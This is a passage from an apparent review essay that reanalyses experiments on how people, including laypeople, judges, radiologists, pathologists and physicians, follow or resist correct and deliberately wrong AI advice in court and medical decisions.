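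Compliance was low again, and the results did not support the prediction about it. In the AI-first group, 24.2% of participants complied with the wrong advice in at least one of their three wrong-advice cases, against 21.1% in the judge-first group, a difference well within the range of chance. These are percentages of participants, not of wrong-advice cases. Across both groups, 59 of the 260 participants complied at least once, so the wrong-advice follow rate was between 7.6% (59 of 780 cases), if each of them complied once, and 22.7%, if each complied all three times.

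At the same step, 29.5% of the AI-first group and 31.3% of the judge-first group answered all three wrong-advice cases correctly. Of the 260 participants, 79 were right all three times and 59 adopted the AI's wrong answer at least once. The remaining 122, or 47%, never did so but chose "medium" at least once.

### Did judging first protect the final decision?

A proposal to make people judge before they see the machine's answer motivated the experiments. Agudo and colleagues found that this improved people's first judgements but did not clearly improve their final ones. In their view, the AI's wrong assessment lowered the judge-first group's accuracy to that of the AI-first group.

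The counts in Experiment 1 support this account fairly well. In the judge-first group, 49 people had the right answer before seeing the AI's assessment and 32 had it afterwards, so at least 17 abandoned a correct judgement. Only ten people in the group ended up with the AI's answer, so at least seven of those 17 changed to "medium".

No group judged the same case twice without an AI, so one cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of being asked again. People may become more cautious simply because someone asks them a second time, especially if this suggests that their first answer was unsatisfactory. The AI-first group also answered twice, and their accuracy hardly changed (26 correct answers, then 28), but they had seen the wrong assessment before both answers.

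The more basic finding that wrong advice changed judgements still holds without the missing group, because comparing the two groups' first answers avoids the problem of repetition. In the wrong-advice case, 34.2% of first answers were correct in the AI-first group and 66.2% in the judge-first group. The AI-first group had to press an extra button to reach the list of answers, which might have led a few lazy participants to confirm the AI's assessment, but that cannot explain the 35 people who pressed the button and then chose "medium".

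The experiments also don't rule out that judging first improves the final decision. In Experiment 1, the judge-first group's final accuracy was 9 percentage points higher than the AI-first group's. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 75 people, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 25. In Experiment 2, the corresponding difference was under 2 points, which makes a large benefit less likely.

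Experiment 2 provides much weaker evidence that the judge-first group became less accurate after seeing the AI's assessment. The group gave their first judgements on the scale from 0 to 100 and their final ones as "high", "medium" or "low". Comparing the two requires deciding where "low" ends on the numerical scale. A participant who first gave a rating of 35 and then chose "medium" may not have changed their mind. For the first judgements, Agudo and colleagues report average ratings, but for the final ones they report the share of participants who were right in all three cases, so readers can't calculate the change in accuracy from these figures.

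Being right in all three cases is also a strict standard. A participant who answered two cases correctly and hesitated over the third counts as inaccurate. About 30% of participants met the standard, so the overall share of correct answers could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone else got all three wrong, to 77%, if everyone else got two right. The 30% figure therefore doesn't show that people were usually wrong when the AI was.

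Álvarez Lafuente solved the problem of scales in a separate experiment by using the same scale before and after the algorithm's verdict. In it, 62 psychology students read seven statements from the threats case and rated the defendant's guilt from 0 to 10. They then read about the use of algorithms in courts, saw an algorithm's verdict that contradicted the statements, and rated the defendant again. Students who had read testimony of innocence started at an average of 4.03, and those who had read testimony of guilt started at 6.94. After the verdict, both groups moved towards the middle, and the remaining difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

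This is a direct measurement of people shifting toward wrong advice after committing to an answer. It also resembles the large number of "medium" answers in the experiments of Agudo and colleagues. But every student saw the algorithm's verdict between the two ratings, so the effect of being asked twice is unknown. The students' first ratings were also much closer to the middle than those in Experiment 2, possibly because the question reminded them that testimony alone is not enough to send someone to prison.

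In a further experiment, Álvarez Lafuente had 111 students read the testimony and the algorithm's contrary verdict, in either order, before giving any rating. The two testimony groups' ratings were again fairly close, and the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). He describes this as a replication. The result is suggestive, but the experiment had no group without the algorithm, and a difference that just misses the threshold is poor evidence that testimony had stopped mattering. He then warned the students that algorithms make errors and asked again, and those who had read testimony of innocence moved back towards innocence. Answering a second time evidently does not always push people to the middle, though here the warning gave them a reason to move away from it.

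Later work from the same laboratory included people who worked without AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had participants sort images of fictitious tissue samples into healthy and diseased. In the last of three experiments, 78 people did the whole task unaided, while 165 had help from an AI that made systematic errors. The aided participants made more errors than the unaided ones, even though the researchers had warned roughly half of them that the AI could be wrong. This strengthens the case that, in a task with a clear rule for the right answer, wrong advice causes errors people would otherwise avoid. It does not show what happens when someone judges a case, sees wrong advice and judges again.

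All these experiments come from Helena Matute's laboratory, and several use the same testimonies. A replication by a different laboratory, with a control group that judges each case twice without advice, would be more informative than another variation from Deusto.

### Why laypeople and easy cases

Agudo and colleagues acknowledge that court and prison officials would have resembled the real users more closely. They chose laypeople because officials are harder to recruit, and because Green and Chen had earlier concluded that laypeople and professionals behave alike when they use such systems. Only 12 of the 150 participants in Experiment 1 had any work or educational experience in justice. RisCanvi predicts future behaviour, but the researchers asked about guilt for a past act because they thought non-experts would find that easier to judge.

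Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, provide some support for the assumption that experts can be misled too. They asked doctors to treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to a drug. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient recovered, but they generally kept trusting the labels, much as internet users had in an earlier version of the task. But the disease and the drug were invented, so the doctors' medical knowledge was of little use. A judge assessing witnesses can draw on years of relevant experience, and neither experiment shows whether that would help.

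Agudo and colleagues also deliberately chose clear-cut testimony, reasoning that if an AI can mislead people even when the verdict is obvious, the problem is serious. They suspected that compliance stayed low because the AI obviously contradicted the witnesses, and that more ambiguous testimony would have raised it.

Compliance would probably be higher in ambiguous cases, but that would not necessarily mean more bias, since weaker evidence gives people more reason to defer. Using easy cases makes it hard to excuse a departure from the testimony as a difficult judgement call. However, officials probably need help most with cases where the evidence conflicts, and these experiments include none.

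### The AI as a second opinion

Based on these results, Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should judge first and the AI should then give a second opinion, warning of possible human errors. Under their proposal, an outside auditor or a committee of people would settle any disagreement between the two. They cite Ben Green, a critic of human-oversight policies, who argues that supervising an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. They also object that people who supervise such systems tend to get the blame when the machine errs, while the machine gets the credit when it is right.

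In one sense, the judge-first group already used the AI as a second opinion. They judged first, saw the AI's assessment and then made the final decision themselves, and at least 17 of them gave up a correct answer. If the proposal is to work better, it has to be because the first judgement stays on record and someone else makes the final decision. In Experiment 1, this would have preserved 49 correct judgements in the wrong-advice case, each visibly contradicting the AI's assessment.

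However, the committee would have to give a third opinion on many files. If the person and the AI are each right two times out of three and their errors are independent, they would disagree in 44% of cases, or more if a rating of "medium" also counts as a disagreement. Using a more accurate AI or limiting the procedure to serious decisions would reduce this number.

Agudo and colleagues did not test the committee. Its members would see the AI's assessment before deciding, much as the AI-first group did. They would also have an explicit human judgement and could discuss the case, but they might still settle on a compromise. One could ask them to assess the file before they learn either verdict, or hide which verdict came from the AI. An experiment could compare these versions using the same nine cases.

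## Other simulated bail, recidivism and sentencing decisions

In most simulated court decisions, participants predict what a defendant will do. They read a short profile of a real defendant and see the prediction of a risk assessment instrument, a statistical tool that scores a defendant's or prisoner's chance of reoffending or missing court. They then say whether they think the defendant will reoffend. The researchers know what the defendant went on to do, so they can check both the participants' predictions and the tool's. But "wrong advice" has a different meaning here than in the Deusto experiments.

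### Planted errors and mispredictions

Agudo and colleagues planted errors that contradicted the testimony, so an attentive reader could notice them. In recidivism experiments, researchers usually leave the tool's predictions unchanged and count a prediction as wrong if later events contradict it. The person reviewing the case can't check for these errors because those events haven't happened yet.

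Suppose a tool correctly estimates that each of 100 defendants has a 30% chance of reoffending, and 30 of them do. If the tool has to answer yes or no, it predicts "no" every time and is wrong about 30 people, whose files don't distinguish them from the other 70. An official who agrees with the tool in all 100 cases follows 30 wrong predictions, but these are not commission errors because nothing in the files contradicted the advice.

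Real tools often mispredict. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite an analysis in which six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. The measure is the chance that a tool rates a random person who goes on to offend or miss court as higher risk than a random person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Some apparent mispredictions may have been correct, since researchers usually count arrests or convictions and many crimes go unreported.

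A person can still correct a tool's wrong predictions if they know something relevant that the tool doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo. But participants in most of these experiments saw only a few lines about age, charge and criminal record, which is roughly the information the tools use, so they had little chance of spotting the tool's errors.

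### A program that was right 68% of the time

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) tested 103 Americans recruited online, about three quarters of whom had served on a jury. Each participant judged 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where judges use a commercial tool called COMPAS in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the defendants' records, including their later offences.

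Participants read a defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, along with a reminder that the program was correct for 68% of defendants, and answered again. The researchers built the program themselves, training it on the Broward County data to be about as accurate as COMPAS, and did not add any errors to its predictions.

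Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%), 340 of them to match the program's answer. The researchers call the effect small. However, participants had already agreed with the program in 3,692 cases, so its answer gave them no reason to change. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to its answer 23% of the time.

Participants' accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. With only two possible answers, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so these figures imply about 230 corrections and 160 new errors. Participants would have gained more by deferring more often, because they kept their own answer in 77% of disagreements, while the program's accuracy and their own initial accuracy imply that the program must have been right in about 64% of them. On these figures, they showed more algorithm aversion than automation bias.

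Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that the advice had more effect when the program predicted no new crime. That is true of the number of disagreements it removed, but not of the share. Participants expected reoffending far more often than the program did, so they initially disagreed with its predictions of no new crime 1,149 times and with its predictions of a new crime only 309 times. After the advice, the first number fell by 210 (18%) and the second by 80 (26%).

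The study also shows that participants could do little about the program's mispredictions. In clear-cut cases where the program predicted no new crime, the researchers estimated that final answers matched its prediction about 82% of the time when the defendant did not reoffend and 88% when the defendant did. This difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for variation between cases. The 88% figure mostly means that participants and the program, working from similar facts, failed to predict the same crimes, whereas the same rate of following wrong advice would look alarming in an experiment with planted errors.

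### Feedback and money

Two follow-up studies tested ways to make people more responsive to the advice, with about 20 new participants in each condition. In the first, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. This did not noticeably change how often they revised their predictions, even when the program was mostly right or mostly wrong in the early cases, but with such small groups the study could have missed a moderate effect. Real judges get much less feedback, and later.

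The second follow-up paid participants according to their answers. Rewarding accuracy had no effect on how they used the advice. Penalising false predictions of crime made participants 6.8 percentage points less likely to predict a crime before they saw any advice, and penalising missed crimes made them 10.9 points more likely to do so. Participants clearly responded to the money, but neither penalty made them more sensitive to the program.

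Participants did revise their predictions more often when their pay depended on agreeing with the program. In one version, they earned £0.10 for agreeing with it, whatever the outcome, earned £0.20 for disagreeing and being right, and lost £0.50 for disagreeing and being wrong. Disagreeing therefore had the higher expected payoff only for someone more than 86% sure of being right. The share of changed predictions rose from 7.6% to about 15.5%, and final accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 61.6% in the original study.

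These payments closely resemble the extra personal penalty for errors made against the advice in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. As the model predicts, participants seem to have followed the advice more. But their decisions also became more accurate, whereas in the model this penalty never improves decisions. This is probably because the model's decision-makers already give advice its proper weight, while these participants gave it too little. An institution could therefore improve decisions by punishing overrides if its officials give advice too little weight, though a sample of about 20 people is weak evidence for this.

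The results of a milder version of the payment are harder to interpret. Participants still earned £0.10 for agreeing with the program, but now gained £0.50 for disagreeing and being right and lost only £0.20 for disagreeing and being wrong, so disagreeing pays for anyone who is at least 43% sure. The share of changed predictions still rose, to about 13.8%, but this measure counts changes in both directions, so some participants may have been abandoning the program's answer to try for the larger prize. Participants' accuracy was 61.3%, no better than in the original study.

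### Scores shown alongside the case

Participants in the studies above had to answer before they saw any advice, but in two other online experiments from 2019, people saw a COMPAS score together with the defendant's profile. The first experiment had 225 participants in three groups of 75, who each judged 40 defendants from Broward County. People without scores judged 54.2% of defendants correctly and people with scores 51.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. COMPAS was right 65% of the time. These results could suggest that people ignored the scores.

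In the second experiment, the same researchers raised each defendant's score by up to three points for one group and lowered it by up to three for the other, on a scale that ended at 10. Participants' own risk scores for the same 40 defendants averaged 5.96 in the first group and 3.88 in the second. Since the two versions of a score differed by at most six points, the participants' average score moved by at least a third of the difference. The scores in the first experiment had probably influenced people too, correcting some answers and spoiling others, so unchanged accuracy is poor evidence that advice has no influence.

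Participants could not have detected the scores that the researchers altered, unlike the errors in the Deusto experiments, because nothing in a profile indicated that a 7 should have been a 4. The researchers attribute the result to anchoring. But participants also had reason to take the score seriously, because the researchers had told them it came from software that uses machine learning to predict crime. Comparing high scores with low ones can't separate these two explanations.

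Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested anchoring more directly in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* by varying when people saw the tool's prediction. They asked 531 laypeople to each read 40 profiles of people sentenced in Pennsylvania and predict who would be rearrested. Some participants saw the tool's prediction immediately, while others answered first and could then revise. Those who saw it immediately did not anchor on it.

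This result is compatible with the altered scores having a large effect, because a prediction can influence people about equally whether they see it before or after forming a view. The participants also judged most cases in under ten seconds, so they may hardly have formed their own view in either condition. Fogliato and colleagues warn that such participants are not representative of experts and make predictions without having to decide anything.

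### Influence that differed with the defendant's race

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether people use the same risk assessment tool differently for Black and white defendants. The researchers built the tool from the records of 47,141 people released before trial in the United States. It used age, type of offence, previous arrests and convictions, and previous failures to appear in court, but not race or gender. Each of 554 laypeople then judged 25 defendants, estimating in steps of 10 percentage points how likely each was to be arrested or miss court if released. Participants earned more for accurate estimates, and only some of them saw the tool's score.

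To measure influence, Green and Chen used a version of weight of advice that compares groups:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

The average was 0.61, so participants who saw the scores moved more than halfway from the unaided estimates to the tool's. Their predictions improved as a result. On the researchers' accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect, unaided participants scored 0.756, aided participants 0.786 and the tool alone 0.807. Among participants who described how they used the scores, the most common answer was that they took them as a starting point, but the few who copied the tool did best.

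When the tool's score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Agudo and colleagues summarise this as people agreeing with the algorithm when it confirmed their prejudices by giving Black defendants high scores and white defendants low ones. The data don't support the part about white defendants, because low scores had no more influence for them than for Black defendants.

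The difference in influence was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but small in percentage points. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and this 1.2-point difference was not significant (p = 0.076). It was significant only in an analysis that treated each prediction separately, even though participants had judged the same defendants many times. An effect of this size would matter mainly for defendants close to a cut-off.

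Participants also went above the tool's score more often for Black defendants (30.0% of predictions) than for white defendants (22.0%). In this analysis, the defendant's race had no significant effect of its own. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and Black defendants in the sample had more of these on average. The tool had already taken these facts into account, so participants counted them twice, much as the radiologists described earlier counted the same shadow on an X-ray twice. Even a reviewer who pays no attention to race could therefore add a racial disparity to the tool's scores.

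### Changing how much risk matters

A judge deciding bail has to weigh the danger of releasing someone against the harm of detaining them, and a risk score covers only the danger. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, therefore asked people to make the decision itself. Their 2,140 lay participants simulated two kinds of government decision, including whether to release defendants before trial.

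The risk assessments made participants give more weight to risk in their decisions. GovTech, a trade publication, reports that participants did not seem to notice this shift, and that it widened the gap between Black and white defendants because Black defendants were more likely to be deemed high risk.

Correct advice can also have this effect. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a person may accept a tool's correct estimate and detain someone they would otherwise have released, because they now tolerate less risk. The rate at which people follow wrong advice would not capture this change, since the advice was correct. Most of the experiments in this section collect only predictions, which would not capture it either, so the experiments may understate how much a tool changes decisions.

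### When a judge and an AI recommend different sentences

Sentencing has no later outcome that could prove a recommendation wrong. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, studied whether lay jurors prefer a judge's recommendation or an AI's. They ran two online experiments in Japan, where citizens decide the verdict and sentence together with professional judges. They recruited 1,735 people for the first experiment and 1,731 for the second. More than half of each group failed at least one of three questions checking that they had read the case properly, which left 787 and 860 for the main analysis.

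Participants read about a woman who strangled her husband, or a man who killed his mother. Some read a version with mitigating circumstances, in which the husband had been violent, or the mother had terminal cancer and wanted to die. Half the participants read that a judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, and the other half read the reverse. All participants then gave their own judgement on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

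Mitigating circumstances lowered the average rating from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. Swapping the two recommendations made no significant difference in either experiment. Watamura and colleagues had expected jurors to side with the judge when a case called for sympathy, but found no such preference.

The experiments can't show whether the AI influenced jurors, because they had no comparison group that saw only one recommendation or none. If each recommendation moved the average juror by two points, the judge's call for prison and the AI's call for a suspended sentence would cancel out, and swapping them would change nothing. Swapping would also change nothing if jurors ignored both. The results suggest that jurors gave the AI about as much weight as an experienced judge, however much that was.

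### Professionals and sitting judges

Almost all of these participants were laypeople. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) set out to compare non-experts with professionals, using a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the Catalan system that the Deusto experiments imitated. Participants predicted whether a released prisoner would commit a new crime and return to prison within two years. The researchers expected the tool to improve predictions and professionals to outperform non-experts. Agudo and colleagues list this study, and an experiment with judges by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), among those that seem to show less automation bias than research in other fields.

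Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, observed eight sitting US state judges with 3 to 26.5 years on the bench. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk scores from nine facts about a defendant. The local court system then converts the scores into recommended conditions of release. The judges thought aloud while making decisions about hypothetical defendants based on real cases. After each decision, they saw an explanation of how changing one fact about the defendant, such as having one fewer conviction, would have changed the recommendation.

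These explanations did not change the judges' decisions. At first the judges thought the alternative facts were real. Once they understood that the facts were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to judge the actual defendant. Coaching did not help. The researchers had hoped that judges would use the explanations to see how sensitive the tool was to small changes. They suspect that legal training made this harder, because it teaches judges to ask what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not if the defendant had been someone else.

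The judges also gave various reasons for following or ignoring the tool's basic recommendations. The study does not show how often wrong advice misleads judges, because the researchers planted no errors in the advice and had no comparison group, and the judges completed only about 35 cases in total.

There is better evidence that judges are susceptible to anchoring in general. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges threw a pair of rigged dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave eight. The roll was obviously irrelevant to the sentence, so this result, unlike the one with altered COMPAS scores, can't be explained as sensible reliance on advice. Professional experience is therefore unlikely to fully protect judges from a misleading risk score. But judges may treat a score differently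 from a dice roll, because they can question it or have views about the tool that produced it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review mainly covers research from 2010 to 2025, find substantial gaps in what is known about how judges respond to AI advice. They describe the effect of algorithmic advice in laboratory studies as modest, citing the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues and one by Green and Chen, both with lay participants.

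### Why the results range from slight to marked

Some of the variation comes from how researchers express their results. For four of the results, the table shows how far people moved towards the advice. The Deusto figure comes from the second experiment, with the AI's "low" and "high" counted as 0 and 100.

| What people judged | When they saw the advice | Movement towards the advice |
|---|---|---|
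| Guilt, from clear testimony | After the testimony, before answering | 11–12% of the distance |
| Defendant's risk, with altered COMPAS scores | With the profile | At least a third of the distance |
| Defendant's risk, with an unaltered score | With the profile | 61% of the distance |
| Whether the defendant would reoffend, yes or no | After a first answer | Switched in 23% of disagreements |

Agudo and colleagues suggest that automation bias is less consistent in judicial experiments, and cite several recidivism studies as evidence, including those of Green and Chen. Yet by this measure, the scores in *Disparate Interactions* had about five times as much influence as the wrong advice in the Deusto experiment. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating influence and harm as the same thing. People in the recidivism studies often moved their predictions a long way towards the tool's,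 but because the tool was usually more accurate than they were, this improved their predictions on average.

The ambiguity of the cases probably explains part of the difference in influence. An AI has much less to add when five witness statements all point the same way than when people see only a few lines about a stranger's criminal record. But the four experiments also differ in many other ways, and none varied ambiguity while keeping the rest of the task the same. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people's final answers differed from the program's more often in cases that were harder to predict. This doesn't show that people resisted its advice in those cases, because they would also have disagreed with it more often before seeing it.

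Stating the tool's accuracy may also matter. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have read "68%" as a hint not to take the program seriously, although participants were right only 60% of the time and so had no reason to reject its advice on that basis. They stated the figure because the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires judges who see COMPAS scores at sentencing to receive warnings about the tool's performance. Agudo and colleagues withheld their AI's accuracy, also for realism. Both choices are defensible, but they simulate courts that differ in what judges are told about the tool.

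Agudo and colleagues also think that answering before seeing the advice may have been critical to the low compliance in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Direct tests offer only limited support for this. Fogliato and colleagues varied the order and found no anchoring, and final decisions in the Deusto experiments were similar in both orders. Without the first answers, though, the final agreement of 77.3% in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could have been mistaken for strong compliance.

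How a study defines wrong advice matters most to what its results mean for oversight. A more careful reviewer could have caught a planted error that contradicts the file, but more care might not have helped with a misprediction. A real risk tool can make both kinds of error. It may produce a wrong prediction from a defendant's correct record, or it may calculate the score from a conviction that belongs to someone else. An official with the correct file could catch the second error. Researchers could plant such errors in a recidivism experiment by showing a score based on five previous convictions next to a file that lists one. They could then measure whether people notice errors that a human check has a fair chance of catching.

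## Experiments with doctors, officials and military cadets

Most participants in the simulated court cases were laypeople. People trained for a task might do better, because they can read the evidence themselves and notice when the advice contradicts it. But expertise can also make people more confident, and so less willing to take any advice, good or bad. Since that alone wouldn't make them a better check on a machine, experiments with professionals need to show whether training helps people reject wrong advice in particular or makes them resist all advice.

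### Radiologists and a sham AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the first ten served to make the system seem credible.

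The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
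| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

These figures compare readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. Neither the study's abstract nor Sánchez's appraisal of it mentions an unaided baseline that would separate the two. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and the correct ones raised it by about 20. The harm was probably still large. If the wrong suggestions had done none, these radiologists would have misjudged four in five of the 12 mammograms without AI.

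The figures also don't measure how often radiologists followed wrong advice, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist who gave a wrong answer did not necessarily give the AI's. Dratsch and colleagues did find that inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which generally means more suspicion of cancer. The average bias score in these cases was 4.0 for inexperienced, 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

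The results seem hard to reconcile with those of Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, whose radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. Agarwal's radiologists estimated probabilities and could adjust them slightly towards the AI's. A radiologist who has to pick a category can't do this, and if two neighbouring categories both seem plausible, a small influence from the AI may decide which one they pick. The sham AI also had a perfect record when the test began, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it.

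Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. These misses are omission errors, and the unaided readings show that most of them would not have happened without the AI. However, the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

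*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a larger simulated study in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. Correct advice reportedly raised the probability of a right answer tenfold, which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

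Rosbach and colleagues measured both outright errors and gradual influence in their tumour-cell experiment. Twenty-eight experts judged 20 images, first alone and then with a real AI model. About half of the model's predictions were highly accurate, and the rest had substantial errors.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. A tissue sample must contain that share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample below this threshold, the laboratory may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

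In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had judged correctly without AI switched to the AI's wrong judgement. An earlier review found similar rates, of 6% to 11%, in other medical fields. But the 7% is a share of all assessments made with AI, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. Experts must therefore have abandoned a larger share of their correct judgements when the AI contradicted them, but the paper does not report that share.

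The experts also moved from the wrong side to the right one with the AI's help, but only 29 times. So when they crossed the line to join the AI, they were more often making an error than correcting one. Yet their estimates became more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A hospital that cared about the average would conclude that the AI helped, while one that used the estimates only to decide which samples to sequence might not. (Some of the 67 crossings were probably just the noise that comes from judging the same image twice.)

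Gradual influence was much more common than crossing the line. Overall, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 in the final estimate, and the expert's first estimate 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have recognised poor predictions and partly discounted them, but the difference could also be a statistical effect. If an expert first says 60% when the truth is 40%, their next estimate would probably be lower even without help, because the first was unusually far off. If the AI predicts 42%, this correction looks like reliance on good advice.

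For half the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned correct judgements, which happened in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition, but it raised the weight they gave the AI's prediction from 0.41 to 0.48. The researchers also conclude that time pressure made the abandoned judgements worse, since their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. But the errors varied widely, and with only 19 cases per condition, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. A countdown also differs from the usual time pressure in pathology, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

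### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

Measures of abandoned judgements leave out cases where the expert was wrong to begin with. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper apparently about the same experiment, examines what happens when the AI makes a mistake similar to the expert's. It uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where inaccurate AI output reinforces a person's own error.

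In one study, experts aligned more closely with the AI when its prediction resembled their own mistaken estimate. They also became more confident when the AI agreed with them. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, time pressure weakened the link between agreement and alignment.

The alignment result alone doesn't prove that the AI reinforced the experts' judgments, because an expert who ignored the AI would still finish close to its prediction whenever it matched their first estimate. The increase in confidence is better evidence, although that increase may be justified if the expert and the AI don't tend to make the same errors.

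False confirmation, in which an AI agrees with a doctor's wrong diagnosis, may account for many of the errors doctors still make when they use an AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. An analysis of wrong advice that counts only changed answers would miss this harm, because the AI did not cause the original mistakes. A second opinion is supposed to catch such mistakes, but false confirmation makes the doctor less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

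### Physicians and language models

In a trial that Sánchez describes, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians to receive either a language model's unmodified suggestions or a version with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they could consult the suggestions or ignore them. Those who received the faulty version reasoned less accurately.

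The trial shows that physicians who had taken the course could still be misled by wrong advice. Because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the damage from faulty suggestions. That would have required an untrained group. The trial also compared faulty advice with unmodified advice, as the mammography experiment did, so part of the difference may come from help that only the group with unmodified advice received. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) call the trial preliminary evidence in *What's the Difference?*, a study of AI symptom checkers.

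*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports another experiment, which recorded what physicians would have answered alone. The 46 physicians answered 736 questions in total, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. They also judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer.

These judgements made a large difference to how physicians responded when the model disagreed with them. Without a supporting source, physicians adopted 34% of the model's correct answers and 8% of its wrong ones. With a supporting source, they adopted 77% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Supporting sources therefore made physicians follow more advice of both kinds, but the gap between correct and wrong advice shrank from 26 percentage points to 12.

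However, the physicians decided for themselves which sources were supportive, so the comparison was not randomised. Someone who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources generously. Wrong answers with plausible sources may also be harder to recognise as wrong. The finding still matters for oversight because a careful reviewer would check the sources, and the physicians who looked at the sources and approved of them were usually misled.

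Physicians can also underuse a language model. Sánchez cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but did not test these explanations. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI erred. They were more susceptible to its errors when they saw its output early and with little help interpreting it. They also sometimes failed to adopt correct suggestions.

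In nearly all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. An exception is *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%. In 12 observations, a pathologist adopted the AI's error and made a less accurate diagnosis as a result.

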